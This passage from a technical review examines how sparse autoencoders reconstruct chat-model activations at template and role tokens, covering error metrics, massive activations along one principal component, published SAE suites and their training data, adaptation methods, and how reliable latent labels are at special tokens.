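The number of unusually strong latents may be a more relevant measure for special tokens. Over 10,000 samples in Qwen2.5 7B, 21.1 per cent of the latents trained on web text exceeded a strength of 10 at least once, compared with 16.6 per cent after block training on chats and 1.0 per cent with FAST. Li and colleagues interpret this as numerical instability. It could also mean that the block-trained SAEs spread a few very long vectors over thousands of latents. At the opening marker, the strongest latent averages 40 in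 the FAST SAE and 7 or 9 in the block-trained SAEs, so the FAST SAE seems to represent much of the long vector with a single latent. Llama 3.1 8B has practically no latents above 10 with any of the training methods.

### Steering with the marker's latent

Li and colleagues also tested whether the latents at special tokens affect the model's answers. They took the most active latent at the opening marker from a FAST SAE and added its direction $d_k$ to the residual stream with strengths $\alpha$ from 0 to 200:

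$$z'=z+\alpha\,d_k.$$

Li and colleagues tried steering on ten prompts and present three. One asks in Chinese for the main difference between a hammer and a magnet. Without steering, Qwen2.5 7B answers in one paragraph, and at a steering strength of 100 it gives a longer answer with a numbered list. They judge the answers better at moderate strengths, roughly 25 to 100 in Qwen and 15 to 25 in Llama 3.1 8B. At higher strengths, the answers become repetitive, include made-up facts or switch language.

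The study concludes that these latents encode something essential to the model's reasoning, but the evidence is weak because it reports no blind ratings and no comparison with a random direction of the same strength. The steering strengths that helped also aren't directly comparable between the two models. The latent normally averages about 40 at the marker in Qwen but only 4.4 in Llama, so the range that helped Llama is three to six times the latent's usual strength. In Qwen, the direction may largely be that of a massive activation, and adding it could change how later layers scale and attend to tokens without conveying any particular meaning. The first version of the study rightly calls the steering experiments preliminary, since they consist of three examples.

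## How should the error at a template token be measured?

The most informative score for a template token compares the SAE's error there with how much the activation at that position varies across conversations. Published scores seldom do this. Most pool all tokens and compare the error with the spread around one overall average, so a few activations with very large norms can make a mediocre SAE look almost perfect. Li and colleagues scored special tokens separately but did not divide the error by the variance.

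### How a good average can hide a failure

Suppose that 2 per cent of the tokens in a set of chats come from the template. An SAE has an FVU of 0.80 at those tokens and 0.20 at all others. If activations vary equally at both kinds of token, the overall FVU is

$$0.02\times 0.80+0.98\times 0.20=0.212.$$

Few readers would notice the difference between an FVU of 0.212 and one of 0.20, even though the SAE fails to explain four fifths of the variance at the template. The average also depends on how much the activations vary, because FVU gives more weight to tokens that vary more. The overall FVU would be 0.201 if template activations varied a tenth as much as the others, and 0.302 if they varied ten times as much. Readers therefore can't work out the FVU at the template from the average.

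Scoring a template token by itself is not enough if its activation has a large constant part. Suppose the activation at the newline before the reply is always the same vector of squared length 100, plus a part that depends on the prompt and has variance 1. An SAE that rebuilds only the constant has a relative error of

$$\frac{1}{100+1}\approx 1\%.$$

An SAE can appear to explain 99 per cent of the activation at a template newline even if its output there is the same whether the user requests a cake recipe or malware. It can learn such a constant output with very few latents. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a latent whose largest activations were at the first token, typically between 14.6 and 14.8. The latent was also weakly active at many later tokens, where they could not interpret it.

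Subtracting the position's own average before computing the variance raises the FVU in this example to 1, which exposes the failure. Common formulas don't subtract that average. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports an "explained variance" without subtracting any average, so it measures the share of squared length that the SAE recovers. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, divides each squared error by the squared length of the activation in training, but in evaluation it compares the total error with the spread around the average of all tokens. That average comes mostly from ordinary words and may be far from the constant at a template token, so either formula could give the failed SAE a score near 99 per cent.

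Centring on a position's own average doesn't work at the opening template tokens. Their activations never vary, so an FVU that divides by their variance is undefined. Software may report a huge number instead if rounding makes the variance slightly larger than zero. At these tokens, the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation is a usable score, because the activations contain no information about the prompt that the reconstruction could lose.

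### One direction with nearly all the variance

Delisle and Tan examined how large this kind of distortion is in practice. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 70B. Their text came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut to passages of at most 128 tokens. It has no chat template, so applying their measurements to turn markers or role tokens is an inference.

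They analyse the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. In these middle layers, PC1 holds between about 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance because a few tokens have massive activations, which lie extremely far out along one direction while all the others stay close together.

The effect on FVU follows from splitting each vector into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

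$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost exactly. In these experiments, error along it made up less than 0.3 per cent of the total error. Dropping the first term therefore gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}\approx\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

For Qwen2.5 7B, the total FVU is 0.00037 and $1-w_1$ is 0.00112. Their ratio is about 0.33, so an SAE that explains 99.96 per cent of the variance misses a third of what lies outside PC1. Delisle and Tan checked the approximation on nine models, and it was accurate to within 0.2 per cent. Six of them are shown here:

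| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

The SAE for Qwen has the lowest total FVU of the nine, about 1/180 that of the SAE for Gemma 2 9B, but it has the highest FVU when PC1 is excluded.

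The same SAE can score differently depending on the length of the test passages. Delisle and Tan ran a published SAE for Pythia 160M on passages of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens. Its total FVU rose from 0.024 to 0.063 and then 0.119, while its FVU outside PC1 stayed between 0.18 and 0.19. Massive activations are most common at the first position, which makes up a smaller share of a longer passage. For the same reason, an SAE could get a better total FVU on short chats than on long ones.

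The relation between the two FVUs is algebraic, so it also holds for chats, but we can't assume that $w_1$ has the same value there as on Wikipedia. There is some reason to expect a high value at template tokens, since Li and colleagues found single latents with average strengths in the hundreds at the opening turn marker in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

### Sixty-three latents for one direction

An SAE could represent PC1 with one latent, but TopK SAEs usually spread it over dozens. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as aligned with PC1 if its absolute cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.1. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents met this criterion in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B. At ordinary tokens, the averages were 3, 1 and 27 respectively. The criterion is loose, and a latent that meets it may also represent something else. Still, if a turn marker has a massive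 activation, most of the latents active there may be reconstructing a constant.

In Qwen, the squared error outside PC1 was also 18 times as large at these tokens as at ordinary ones. In GPT-2 and Pythia 1.4B, it was less than half as large as at ordinary tokens, so using latents for PC1 does not always leave an unusually large error outside it.

A small example shows why many latents can do the work of one. Suppose an activation is $(120,0)$, with PC1 along the horizontal axis. A latent with direction $(1,0)$ and strength 120 reconstructs it exactly. So do two tilted latents with strength 100 each:

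$$100\,(0.6,\,0.8)+100\,(0.6,\,-0.8)=(120,\,0).$$

The vertical parts of the tilted latents cancel. TopK limits how many latents are active but ignores their strength, so it only weakly favors using the single latent when there are unused slots. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the latents can tilt in many ways, and each training run may produce a different tilt.

As a result, the latents that seem most important are the least reproducible. To rank latents, Delisle and Tan set each one to zero in the reconstruction and measured the rise in the model's loss. They trained further SAEs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training data. They counted a latent as shared if another SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 46.6 per cent of all latents were shared, but only 5.5 per cent of the top 50 were. Across five models,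 an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

In the small example, setting one tilted latent to zero leaves $(60,\,\pm 80)$, which has a large vertical part that the original activation lacked. The loss may therefore rise because the vertical parts no longer cancel, whatever the latent represents. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and two Pythia models, this caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage caused by removing the whole latent.

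The ranking of latents can depend on the loss at a single position. When Delisle and Tan ignored the loss at the first position, without retraining, the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents that recurred rose from 5.5 to 70 per cent. The ranking also depends on how a latent is removed. When they replaced a latent's activation with another of its positive values instead of zero, the share was 83 per cent in GPT-2 but only 27.5 per cent in Pythia 1.4B. Zeroing therefore causes much of the instability in some models but less in others.

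Labels for these latents are also poor. One language model labeled Qwen's 100 most important latents, and another used the labels to predict where the latents were active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.52 or 0.59, depending on which model wrote the labels, compared with 0.79 or 0.76 for randomly chosen latents.

### Taking PC1 out

The repair that Delisle and Tan propose, called bypass, keeps PC1 away from the SAE. With $\mu$ for the average activation and $v_1$ for PC1's direction, they compute

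$$c=v_1^{\top}(x-\mu),\qquad \hat{x}=\mu+\text{SAE}(x-\mu-c\,v_1)+c\,v_1.$$

The SAE learns to reconstruct only what remains, and the language model still receives the large component that it needs for attention. The table shows the effect at 64 active latents:

| Model | Top 50 shared, standard | Top 50 shared, bypass | Fall in error outside PC1 | Fall in splicing damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
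| GPT-2 small | 5.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 93.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |

Splicing damage is the rise in cross-entropy loss. The ranking becomes far more stable in every model where it was unstable, but the gain in reconstruction is large only in Qwen. Part of the gain comes from the extra number $c$, which a standard SAE lacks. With 63 latents plus $c$, bypass kept 99.4 per cent of its reconstruction gain in Qwen and 68 to 80 per cent in three other models.

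Researchers who already have an SAE can drop the latents aligned with PC1 from the ranking without changing the SAE itself. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of the latents in use, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 latents recur in other training runs.

Delisle and Tan also compared bypass with whitening, which rescales the activations so that all directions vary by similar amounts. In Qwen, whitening cut the error outside PC1 by 39.4 per cent but raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, so total FVU alone would not show the improvement.

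Bypass carries the PC1 component past the SAE without explaining it, so any information about the conversation in that direction never reaches the latents. To see how much of the component varies, Delisle and Tan replaced it at each token with the average for that position in the sequence. This left the loss of Llama 3.1 8B at 2.600 and barely changed it in GPT-2 and the Gemma models. In Qwen, the loss rose from 2.58 to 4.44, probably because Qwen's long vectors are not tied to a fixed position. Leaving out the first position cut PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama, but the share stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen. In chats, averaging over tokens with the same function in the template would therefore be better than averaging over tokens at the same position.

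Crosscoders have the same weakness. In Pythia 1.4B, bypass raised the share of recurring top latents from 3 or 4 per cent to between 83 and 93 per cent. This casts only slight doubt on the template latents that Minder and colleagues found, because they selected latents by comparing the lengths of each latent's two directions, and Gemma 2 2B is one of the least affected models.

### Published SAEs

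Delisle and Tan also tested 50 published SAEs from five suites, and another SAE for Pythia at several settings. The ratio in the table is the FVU outside PC1 divided by the total FVU, so a ratio of 1 means PC1 causes no distortion.

| SAEs | Median ratio | Treatment of unusual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 1.02 | start, end and padding tokens left out |
| OpenAI, for GPT-2 | 1.03 | every vector rescaled to the same length |
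| Gemma Scope | 1.05 | start, end and padding tokens left out |
| Pythia 160M | 1.5 | long passages, all tokens kept |
| Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3 1B | 2.1 | start, end and padding tokens left out |
| Qwen Scope, for Qwen3 8B | 98.8 | all tokens kept |

The low ratios are reassuring for ordinary words, though Gemma Scope's ratios vary around the median. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the ratio is 1.56, so an FVU of 0.18 corresponds to 0.28 outside PC1. The ratios also depend on how the vectors are treated, as listed in the last column. One of OpenAI's SAEs has a ratio of 1.03 with the rescaled vectors and 10.9 with the original ones.

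Qwen Scope shows most clearly that an SAE can fail badly at a few tokens and get a better total score because of them. Its training excluded activations of extreme length. At layer 18, an SAE with 50 active latents has a total FVU of 0.225 when the test includes every token and 0.329 without the longest 0.8 per cent of vectors, so the long vectors improve the score. Yet with them included, the FVU outside PC1 is 20.8, which means the error there is about twenty times that of guessing the average.

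Delisle and Tan reproduced the problem by training their own SAEs without the longest vectors. On the remaining tokens, the SAE for GPT-2 performed as well as a standard one. On all tokens, its total FVU was 3.5, compared with 0.004 for the standard SAE, and splicing it in raised the model's loss by about 1.2 more than splicing in the standard one.

Leaving such tokens out of the test is also common. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* excludes tokens whose squared length exceeds 20 times the median, because they account for nearly all of the error at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3 8B. The rule removes at most 0.9 per cent of tokens in any of the paper's five models. This is reasonable in a study of ordinary text, but in a chat the same rule could remove the turn markers or newlines that a safety researcher wants to examine, and the published score would then not cover them.

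### A procedure for chat tokens

The error is better measured after sorting template tokens by function. In Gemma's format, the newline after "user" and the newline after "model" belong in separate groups, although they are the same vocabulary item. The turn marker that opens the conversation should also be separate from later ones. Suppose one turn marker in three has a massive activation of 300 along some direction and the others have 0. Pooling them creates a variance of $300^2\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac23=20{,}000$ along that direction. If all other directions together have a variance of 100, an SAE could capture none of that 100 and still have an FVU of about 0.005.

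For each group $p$, the error should then be compared with the spread around that group's own average $\bar{x}_p$:

$$\text{FVU}_p=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_p-\hat{x}_p\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_p-\bar{x}_p\rVert^2}.$$

This score can exceed 1 for a harmless-looking reason. Take the newline with a constant of squared length 100 and a variable part of variance 1. If the SAE rebuilds the variable part perfectly but misses the constant by a vector of squared length 2, $\text{FVU}_p$ is 2, although no information about the prompt is lost. Splitting the error $e=x_p-\hat{x}_p$ separates the two problems:

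$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e\rVert^2=\lVert\bar{e}\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e-\bar{e}\rVert^2.$$

The term $\lVert\bar{e}\rVert^2$ measures the error that is the same in every conversation, and the other term measures the error that changes with the prompt. Both are worth reporting, each divided by the variance. At the fixed opening tokens the activation doesn't vary, so there is only constant error, which should be divided by the squared length of the activation instead.

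Even this score can stay low when the SAE loses a small but important signal. For example, if a direction that separates refused from accepted requests holds 2 per cent of the variance at the last newline, losing it completely adds only 0.02 to $\text{FVU}_p$. A researcher who cares about refusal should also compute the FVU along that direction, using the formula for PC1, which works for any direction.

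The next step is to test how the errors affect the reply. Only the template activations before the reply should be replaced with their reconstructions, because splicing in reconstructions at every token would mix the template's errors with those at ordinary words. The score is the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions over a reply that the original model wrote. This test is necessary because reconstruction error does not reliably predict how much harm splicing does. Gao and colleagues found that normalised error fell in the last two layers of GPT-2 small, while splicing did more harm there than in earlier layers.

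Both parts of this test have precedents. Minder and colleagues replaced activations only at template tokens and measured the effect on the reply, though they swapped activations between two models instead of using SAE reconstructions. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trained some of its comparison SAEs by inserting reconstructions into a middle stretch of text and computing the KL divergence on the tokens that followed.

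The score should include the first reply token, which Minder and colleagues left out of theirs. SAE splicing replaces the activation at the last template token with a reconstruction, and the prediction of the first reply token tests that reconstruction most directly. The early reply tokens should also be scored separately, as they were in that experiment.

A small divergence is ambiguous, since reply tokens can attend directly to the user's words and may not need the template. Replacing each template activation with its group average $\bar{x}_p$ provides a baseline. *SharedSAE* similarly uses an average activation instead of zeros as the baseline for its splicing score. For template tokens, the score would be

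$$R=1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{average}}}.$$

$R = 1$ means the SAE preserves everything that affects these predictions, and $R = 0$ means it does no better than a constant. If $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{average}}$ is close to zero, the model hardly uses the variable information at those tokens in this test, and $R$ cannot be interpreted. The template tokens should be spliced one group at a time and then all together, because several of them may hold the same information. Generating new replies would also show whether the model now refuses a request it used to answer.

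To test whether an SAE's error is unusually harmful, some studies compare it with a random change of the same size. The result depends on how the random change is made. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an early study found that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes did, but two follow-up studies found that the difference disappeared with another kind of random change. A control at template tokens could use errors from the same position in other conversations, which have a realistic size and direction but are unrelated to the current prompt.

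## Which positions did the published SAEs learn from?

Most published SAEs were trained on web text with no chat template. A few were trained on real conversations, but their documentation does not specify which template tokens the training included. Anyone who wants to read latents at a role token therefore has to find out which model the activations came from and what text it was given, and the name of a release usually gives only the model.

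Three suites cover many of the open models that researchers study. *Llama Scope* has 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, in five sizes and in both base and chat versions. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen team, 2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Two smaller projects also cover chat models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three Qwen3 chat models and promised to release the weights later. The company Goodfire has released SAEs for two Llama chat models. In the table, "not stated" means the training description omits that detail.

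| SAEs | Model | Training text | Chat template | Left out of training | Score on chat data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B, base | SlimPajama, up to 1,024 tokens per document | none | begin- and end-of-text tokens | rise in loss and L0 |
| Gemma Scope, base (Lieberum and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B, base | same kind of text as Gemma 1's pretraining data | none | BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens | rise in loss and FVU |
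| Gemma Scope, chat (Lieberum and colleagues) | Gemma 2 9B, chat | the same web documents | user and model prefixes around each document | the user prefix as well | rise in loss and FVU |
| Gemma Scope 2, base (McDougall and colleagues) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base | same kind of text as Gemma 3's pretraining data | none | not stated | none |
| Gemma Scope 2, chat (McDougall and colleagues) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, chat | Gemma's replies to prompts from two chat collections | not stated, probably yes | not stated | none |
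| *Qwen-Scope* | six base models; Qwen3.5 27B, chat | in-house pretraining data | not stated | very long activations, cut-off not stated | none |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (He and colleagues) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | not stated | not stated | none for reconstruction |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, chat | LMSYS-Chat-1M, real chat logs | not stated | not stated | not stated |

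The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs have a misleading name. Their training activations come from chat models, but the input text was educational web pages, and the reconstruction scores come from held-out pages of the same kind. To look for refusal latents, He et al. then took a harmful request and a refusal, kept only the activations at the assistant's tokens, and picked the latents that were active there most often and most strongly. Steering with such latents can show that they influence refusal, but it doesn't measure how much of the activation at those tokens the SAE misses.

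*Llama Scope* tested its SAEs on about 4,000 chat histories from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Splicing in the layer-15 SAE with 128,000 latents raised the loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 in the base model, at the same L0. *Llama Scope* warns against concluding that the SAE suits the chat model better, since predictions on the chat data may be harder to disturb. Only the last-layer SAEs did clearly worse on the chat model than on the base model. The test does not report results for template tokens separately or measure reconstruction error. The suite's formula for explained variance would not have helped much at template tokens, because it does not subtract an average.

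Long conversations add a smaller problem, because these SAEs were trained on documents of at most 1,024 tokens. On documents of 8,192 tokens, their squared error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12 per cent higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. Both the position and the identity of a turn marker late in a long chat would therefore fall outside the training data.

### Gemma Scope 2 and its chat data

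Gemma Scope 2 is the largest release with SAEs adapted to conversations. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (19 December 2025), recommends its chat tools for studying jailbreaks, refusal and whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. Whether the training included the last template tokens matters especially for studying refusal.

For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the finished base-model SAEs on conversations instead of training new ones on web text. The users' prompts came from two open collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the matching Gemma model generated the replies. This is a clear improvement on the 2024 chat SAEs, because the model prefix now follows a real request and precedes Gemma's own answer.

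The technical paper does not mention the user prefix, and it mentions BOS only when describing the evaluation. It says that it discusses training in detail only where the method differs from the original release. Taken literally, this means that training again excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens, and perhaps the user prefix. The paper does not say whether the prompts included multi-turn conversations or, if they did, how the old rule for the prefix would apply to later turns, where the prefix's activations can vary. It also doesn't give the number of chat tokens used in fine-tuning.

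McDougall and colleagues computed their reconstruction scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the pretraining distribution, masking padding, start and end tokens. They report no comparison of base and chat SAEs on conversations, so the benefit of the chat fine-tuning is unknown. They say that starting from the base SAEs speeds up training and makes the two versions directly comparable. They also cite the earlier transfer experiments by Kissane and colleagues to support the view that the SAEs remain interpretable, but those experiments did not check interpretability after the extra training.

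Each chat SAE began as a copy of a base SAE with the same architecture, dictionary size and target L0. Outsiders could run the missing comparison by running both on the same conversations and computing the error separately for each template position. This would show what the chat data changed.

Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model gives much less detail. It lists layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, but not the chat data, the template or the excluded tokens. Its example of a folder's contents also names the wrong model, the 270-million-parameter base version.

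### Chat logs and thinking tags

Goodfire chose chat logs after trying other data. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the company tested several combinations of datasets for an earlier SAE on Llama 3 8B and found that LMSYS-Chat-1M gave the most effective latents for chat applications. It gives no scores for the alternatives.

Goodfire described its later SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B as building on this work. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M date from 2023, before either model existed. Unless Goodfire generated new replies, the SAEs learned from the Llama models' activations on answers that other models wrote.

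The released dictionaries are also incomplete. Goodfire removed about 30 per cent of the latents from the 8B SAE and 3.5 per cent from the 70B SAE, partly because they were never active and partly because they represented harmful content. A safety researcher may be looking for the harmful-content latents. If a removed latent would have been active after a harmful request, its contribution now ends up in the reconstruction error.

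Reasoning models also use markers to separate their working from the final answer. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes separate SAEs for text with and without the working, trained on layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The SAE for text with the working learned from 108 million tokens in sequences of 1,024, or about 105,000 full sequences. The source dataset, DeepMath-103K, has about 103,000 problems. If each problem supplied one sequence, most sequences reached the 1,024-token limit, and truncation would often have removed the marker that closes the working.

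*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained its SAEs on 430,122 activations, each averaged over a sentence of reasoning, with only three latents active at a time. These SAEs are suited to classifying steps in an argument, but they were not trained on activations at single markers. Goodfire also lists open SAEs for DeepSeek-R1, at layer 37, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at layer 15.

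### Adapting an SAE instead of starting again

Training a new SAE on chats takes a lot of compute for a large model, but some alternatives take less. The simplest is to mix chats with other text. *Towards Interpretable and Inference-Optimal CoT Reasoning with Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Generation* (Zhao, Shankarampeta and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on equal parts of mathematics problems and chat dialogues, but it studied reasoning and did not compare the mixture with either kind of text alone. A mixture keeps the dictionary useful for ordinary prose but dilutes the template. If 2 per cent of chat tokens come from the template, only 1 per cent of the tokens in an equal mixture with web text do.

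Another option is to continue training an existing SAE for a short time, as in the 5-million-token repair of the Mistral SAE. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, showed that the choice of loss also matters at this stage. For the last 25 million training tokens, Karvonen added the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the SAE spliced in. McDougall and colleagues used the same approach for "a select few" of their SAEs, with the loss

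$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\text{MSE}+\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta},\qquad \alpha\approx\frac{\text{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The factor $\alpha$ is needed to bring the two terms to the same scale, because their ratio ranged from 50 to 1,000 in Karvonen's experiments. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when computing gradients. $\beta$ is the weight of the KL term, and $\beta=1$ gives Karvonen's version.

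In Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, this short stage removed 20 to 50 per cent of the rise in cross-entropy loss that splicing caused. It usually matched or beat training with the KL term throughout, though not with only 20 active latents per token. On SAEBench, it made ReLU SAEs better at some tasks, such as detecting a concept from a single latent, and worse at others, such as removing a spurious correlation from a classifier.

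A KL term could be especially useful for template tokens, which have little weight in the usual loss. If a poor reconstruction at the newline before a reply disturbs the whole reply, the KL term penalizes that error at every reply token it affects. This is an inference, since Karvonen tested base models, and the benefit would require fine-tuning on complete conversations in the right template.

### A second SAE for the remaining error

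Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the original SAE unchanged and train a small second one to predict its error. The second SAE reads the same activation $x$, but its target is $e=x-\hat{x}$. Adding its output $\hat{e}$ to the original reconstruction gives

$$x\approx\hat{x}+\hat{e}.$$

The add-on had 1,024 latents, with an average of five active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens per subject. Koriagin and colleagues tested it on chemistry, Russian text and United Nations debates. The gains were larger when the original SAE did worse. On Russian text, explained variance rose from 0.455 to 0.725 when the add-on was used with their own SAE for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 0.657 to 0.713 with an SAE from Llama Scope.

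For the debates, they also compared the add-on with other ways of adapting the Qwen SAE:

| Method | Explained variance, debates | Explained variance, web text | L0, debates | L0, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.693 | 0.719 | 56 | 50 |
| Add-on SAE | 0.774 | 0.719 | 61 | 50 |
| 1,024 new latents in the original SAE | 0.774 | 0.716 | 64 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 0.850 | 0.515 | 50 | 81 |

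Full fine-tuning reconstructed the debates best, with the fewest active latents, but did much worse on web text. That may be acceptable to someone who studies only chats. Fine-tuning can also change what activates the original latents, which is a problem for anyone who relies on labels written for them. The add-on avoids this, but it did only slightly better than inserting the same number of new latents into the original SAE.

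None of the three subjects involved a chat template, and template tokens raise a problem that the scores would not show. An add-on can correct the reconstruction without correcting the list of active latents. In the earlier example of an unusually long vector, the SAE reconstructed $(24,0)$ as $(54.72,0)$ because two of its three active latents were false positives. One new latent contributing $(-30.72,0)$ would reduce the error to zero, but the two false positives would still be active and a reader would still see their labels.

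### Leaving template tokens out

*Qwen-Scope* reports filtering activations with very large norms out of training for stability. Excluding them also makes average scores easier to interpret, because a few large vectors no longer dominate the average.

The SAE's behaviour at the excluded positions is arbitrary, and the software gives no warning of this. A Qwen-Scope SAE with $k=50$ still returns up to 50 active latents at a position excluded from its training, and each may have a plausible label. The filter affected Qwen3 1.7B and 8B most, especially at the first token of a sequence. That token can be almost any word in web text, but in a Qwen conversation it is a turn marker, so the position most likely to be missing from training is a template token in every chat. Since the cut-off is not stated, users cannot check whether a particular activation falls outside the range the SAE learned from.

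Researchers can also exclude template tokens later, when they choose which latents to study. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of training chat models on preferences. They trained SAEs on chat dialogues and followed the latent with the highest average activation in each model family. When choosing these latents, they skipped special tokens, early template positions and positions where the same token appears across many prompts. This is sensible because a latent that mainly reconstructs a massive activation could otherwise rank first.

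But the rule about repeated tokens also excludes the newline before the reply, where a latent may carry information about the request. Sinha and colleagues report that one of the methods, ORPO, sharply weakened the chosen latent in the Llama and Qwen models, but they selected that latent for its activity at content words. Their crosscoders use the final token of the prompt, which is a template token if the prompts were in chat format. The two parts of the study may therefore describe different kinds of position. The SAE results also call for some caution because the training used only 200,000 tokens, and because the chosen latents are numbered 15132 and 6910, which exceed the stated dictionary size of 4,096.

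A better exclusion rule would depend on whether the activation varies. Excluding the fixed opening of a Gemma conversation loses no information about the user, but excluding the five template tokens after the message can. Excluding tokens by vocabulary item can't separate these cases, because the same turn marker opens the conversation and introduces the reply, and excluding them by length can't separate them reliably. Developers could instead exclude the fixed opening by position, keep the later template tokens, and publish the list of exclusions with the weights, so that software can return no latents at positions the SAE wasn't trained on.

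## Do the latents active at a role token mean what their labels say?

In most cases, nobody has checked whether a latent's label is accurate at role tokens. Labels usually describe what a latent does in web text, and it can be active at a role token for other reasons. This can matter a lot. In a 2024 study of refusal, one SAE reconstructed chats only moderately worse than another, but its latents at the end of a harmful request were much harder to connect with harm or refusal.

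### How a latent gets its label

The language model that writes a label is usually given passages from web pages. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 40 passages with weak to strong activations to write each label, and 200 to score it. For SAEs with 32,768 latents, the labels scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Other procedures give the labelling model only the passages where the latent is most active.

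Suppose a latent is active in web text after a speaker's name in interviews, play scripts and court transcripts. The label "start of a quoted speaker" fits these cases and predicts new ones well. In a chat model, the same latent is also active at the word "assistant" in every template header. The model may represent the assistant as another quoted speaker, in which case the label holds. But web text can't distinguish this explanation from two others: the latent might respond to any short name before a line break, or the activation vector at "assistant" might have such a large norm that it pushes many unrelated latents over their thresholds.

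Such a latent might be active at one in 1,000 ordinary tokens, in both chats and web text. A 400-token exchange would then contain an average of 0.4 activations at ordinary tokens, plus one at "assistant". About 70 per cent of the latent's activations in chats would be at a token that the labelling model was never shown.

Some labelling procedures deliberately exclude template tokens. In the 2025 paper *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a model labels each latent using ten documents that activate it and ten that do not. The prompt instructs the model to ignore activations on the end-of-turn token as "just a technical marker for the end of text". If a latent carries information about the user's request at that token, its label will omit that information.

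A high label score is also weak evidence that a latent represents something the model has learned. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Labels for the SAEs' latents could still score highly.

### One refusal direction, two training texts

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested whether the training text changes which concepts an SAE finds. They trained two SAEs on layer 13 of the 24-layer Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using text from the Pile and the other using conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. They put both datasets in Qwen's chat template, presenting each Pile document as a user message. The Pile SAE was therefore trained on template tokens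 too, but those tokens rarely followed a real request.

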